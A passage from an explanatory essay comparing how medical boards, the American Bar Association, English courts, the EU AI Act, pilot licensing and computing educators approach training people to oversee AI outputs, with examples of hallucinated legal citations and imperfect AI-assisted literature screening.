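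In the United States, state boards license doctors. Their national federation's 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. Under the guidance, doctors should be prepared to give their reasons for following an AI recommendation and should document why they depart from one.

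That difference could encourage overreliance, because doctors have to add a note only when they override the software. A board could remove the incentive by asking for a brief reason whether they agree with the software or override it, though this would take more of their time.

The guidance is advice to the boards, which often learn about a doctor's mistakes from complaints after a patient has been harmed. Doctors already have to show domain expertise by passing medical exams before they practise independently. Quinn and Liu would also like medical students to reach a set level of unaided skill before they use AI, but neither body's guidance requires this.

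### Lawyers and the tools they choose

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more specific about AI literacy. It advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the particular generative AI tools they use. They don't have to be experts and can draw on other people's expertise. Managers should make sure their staff are trained. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

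The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts. She wouldn't necessarily have to read them all if she had already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. The test gives her some evidence of how the tool fails, which a general course can't.

But a small test can be falsely reassuring. If 5% of summaries contain a serious error and she checks 20, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that she sees none. The opinion doesn't prescribe a sample size or an acceptable error rate. It is also advisory, and state courts and disciplinary bodies are the ones that punish lawyers.

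In June 2025 the English High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that didn't exist. In one, 18 of the 45 citations were to non-existent cases, and the solicitor had relied on research his own client had done with AI. The judges noted that lawyers already had plenty of guidance and held that guidance alone was not enough. They wanted the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

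More legal education wasn't the obvious remedy for the sanctioned lawyers Kapur mentions. A firm could instead refuse to file any document until a named person has opened every case it cites. This is a design-first measure, but someone with legal training still has to judge whether the real cases support the argument.

| Rule or guidance | Who tests the overseer? | Order of learning | Closest view |
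|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody, since the duty concerns the system | None | Design-first |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The employer, by a method of its choice | None | Elements of all three |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Nobody has to | None | None in particular |
| Conventional pilot licence | Examiners, before and after qualifying | Basic flying, then the airliner | Foundations-first |
| Multi-crew pilot licence | Instructors throughout, then examiners | Basic flying first, crew work early | Integrated, after a short foundation |
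| Medical guidance | Examiners, on medicine but not on oversight of AI | None for AI | Assumes the foundation |
| Legal guidance | Examiners, on law but not on oversight of AI | None for AI | Assumes the foundation |

### Computing teachers disagree about the first year

Programmers generally don't need a licence, so universities and employers decide what they should know. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions that the Computing Research Association held with 202 people involved in AI education, mostly at American universities. Many favoured barring AI tools from introductory programming courses so that students build the necessary skills. Students would learn to use the tools in later courses, such as software engineering, and spend more time evaluating and debugging AI-written code.

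This is the foundations-first view, but other participants would encourage AI tools from the first course, and the report describes the question as a key debate. Participants agreed more on teaching advanced students to criticise and debug AI-generated code. Only 64 of the 202 took part in the discussions on what to teach and how, and the report doesn't give the number of them who supported a ban.

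Cowit and colleagues also used Google's Gemini to summarise the transcripts. Two people checked a sample of the summaries against the transcripts, and a third read all the transcripts, but the team couldn't rule out invented material in the summaries. They present their recommendations as a starting point for discussion, not as best practice.

Some participants thought banning AI entirely would be impractical and counterproductive. They suggested having students document their prompts and reasoning, and testing students in class or orally without AI. These measures resemble Mısır's paper exams and face-to-face questioning.

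### What researchers need when they use language models

Scientists who use language models to summarise papers or analyse data are also overseers, usually without a licence or an exam in checking the results. In *What Does It Take to Research with AI?*, Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 articles on what such researchers need to know and grouped the competencies they found into eight categories. "Domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs" had the most mentions (123), followed by deciding when and how to use AI (55). Prompting had 38, and AI literacy and technical knowledge had 16.

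Like Quinn and Kapur, the review treats domain knowledge as a prerequisite for meaningful critical evaluation. This supports the foundations-first view, but less strongly than the 123 mentions might suggest. The group with that total also includes scepticism, checking sources and taking responsibility, so the total doesn't show how often the articles meant knowledge of the subject. The counts also combine a manual analysis with an AI-assisted one and include some mentions twice.

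A larger problem is that counting mentions shows what authors consider important, not what helps people catch errors. A researcher may also need domain expertise when she checks an output without needing all of it before she first uses the tool. The review gives graduate schools a reason to teach both the subject and how to check outputs, but no evidence on which to teach first.

Ribeiro and colleagues had to oversee AI themselves. They screened 194 candidate articles by hand and chose 40, then ran an AI-supported screening of the same 194. The software selected 17 of those 40, plus one that they then rejected. If their own selection was right, relying on the software alone would have missed 23 relevant articles. They could discover this only because they had also screened the articles by hand.

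Alenezi (2026), in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, similarly concludes from a review of 48 studies that educating software engineers for judgement, verification and the coordination of AI systems is more important than teaching them only to produce code.

Employers may value one kind of knowledge most and still train people in another. *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 40 managers, architects and other staff at a large embedded-software company. The participants valued employees' domain knowledge most. But when they chose which skills the company most needed to build in-house, they picked developing AI agents, using AI for software engineering, and prompting. They may have assumed that engineers would keep learning about the company's products through their daily work. That will be harder if, as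 the participants expected, agents take over the implementation.
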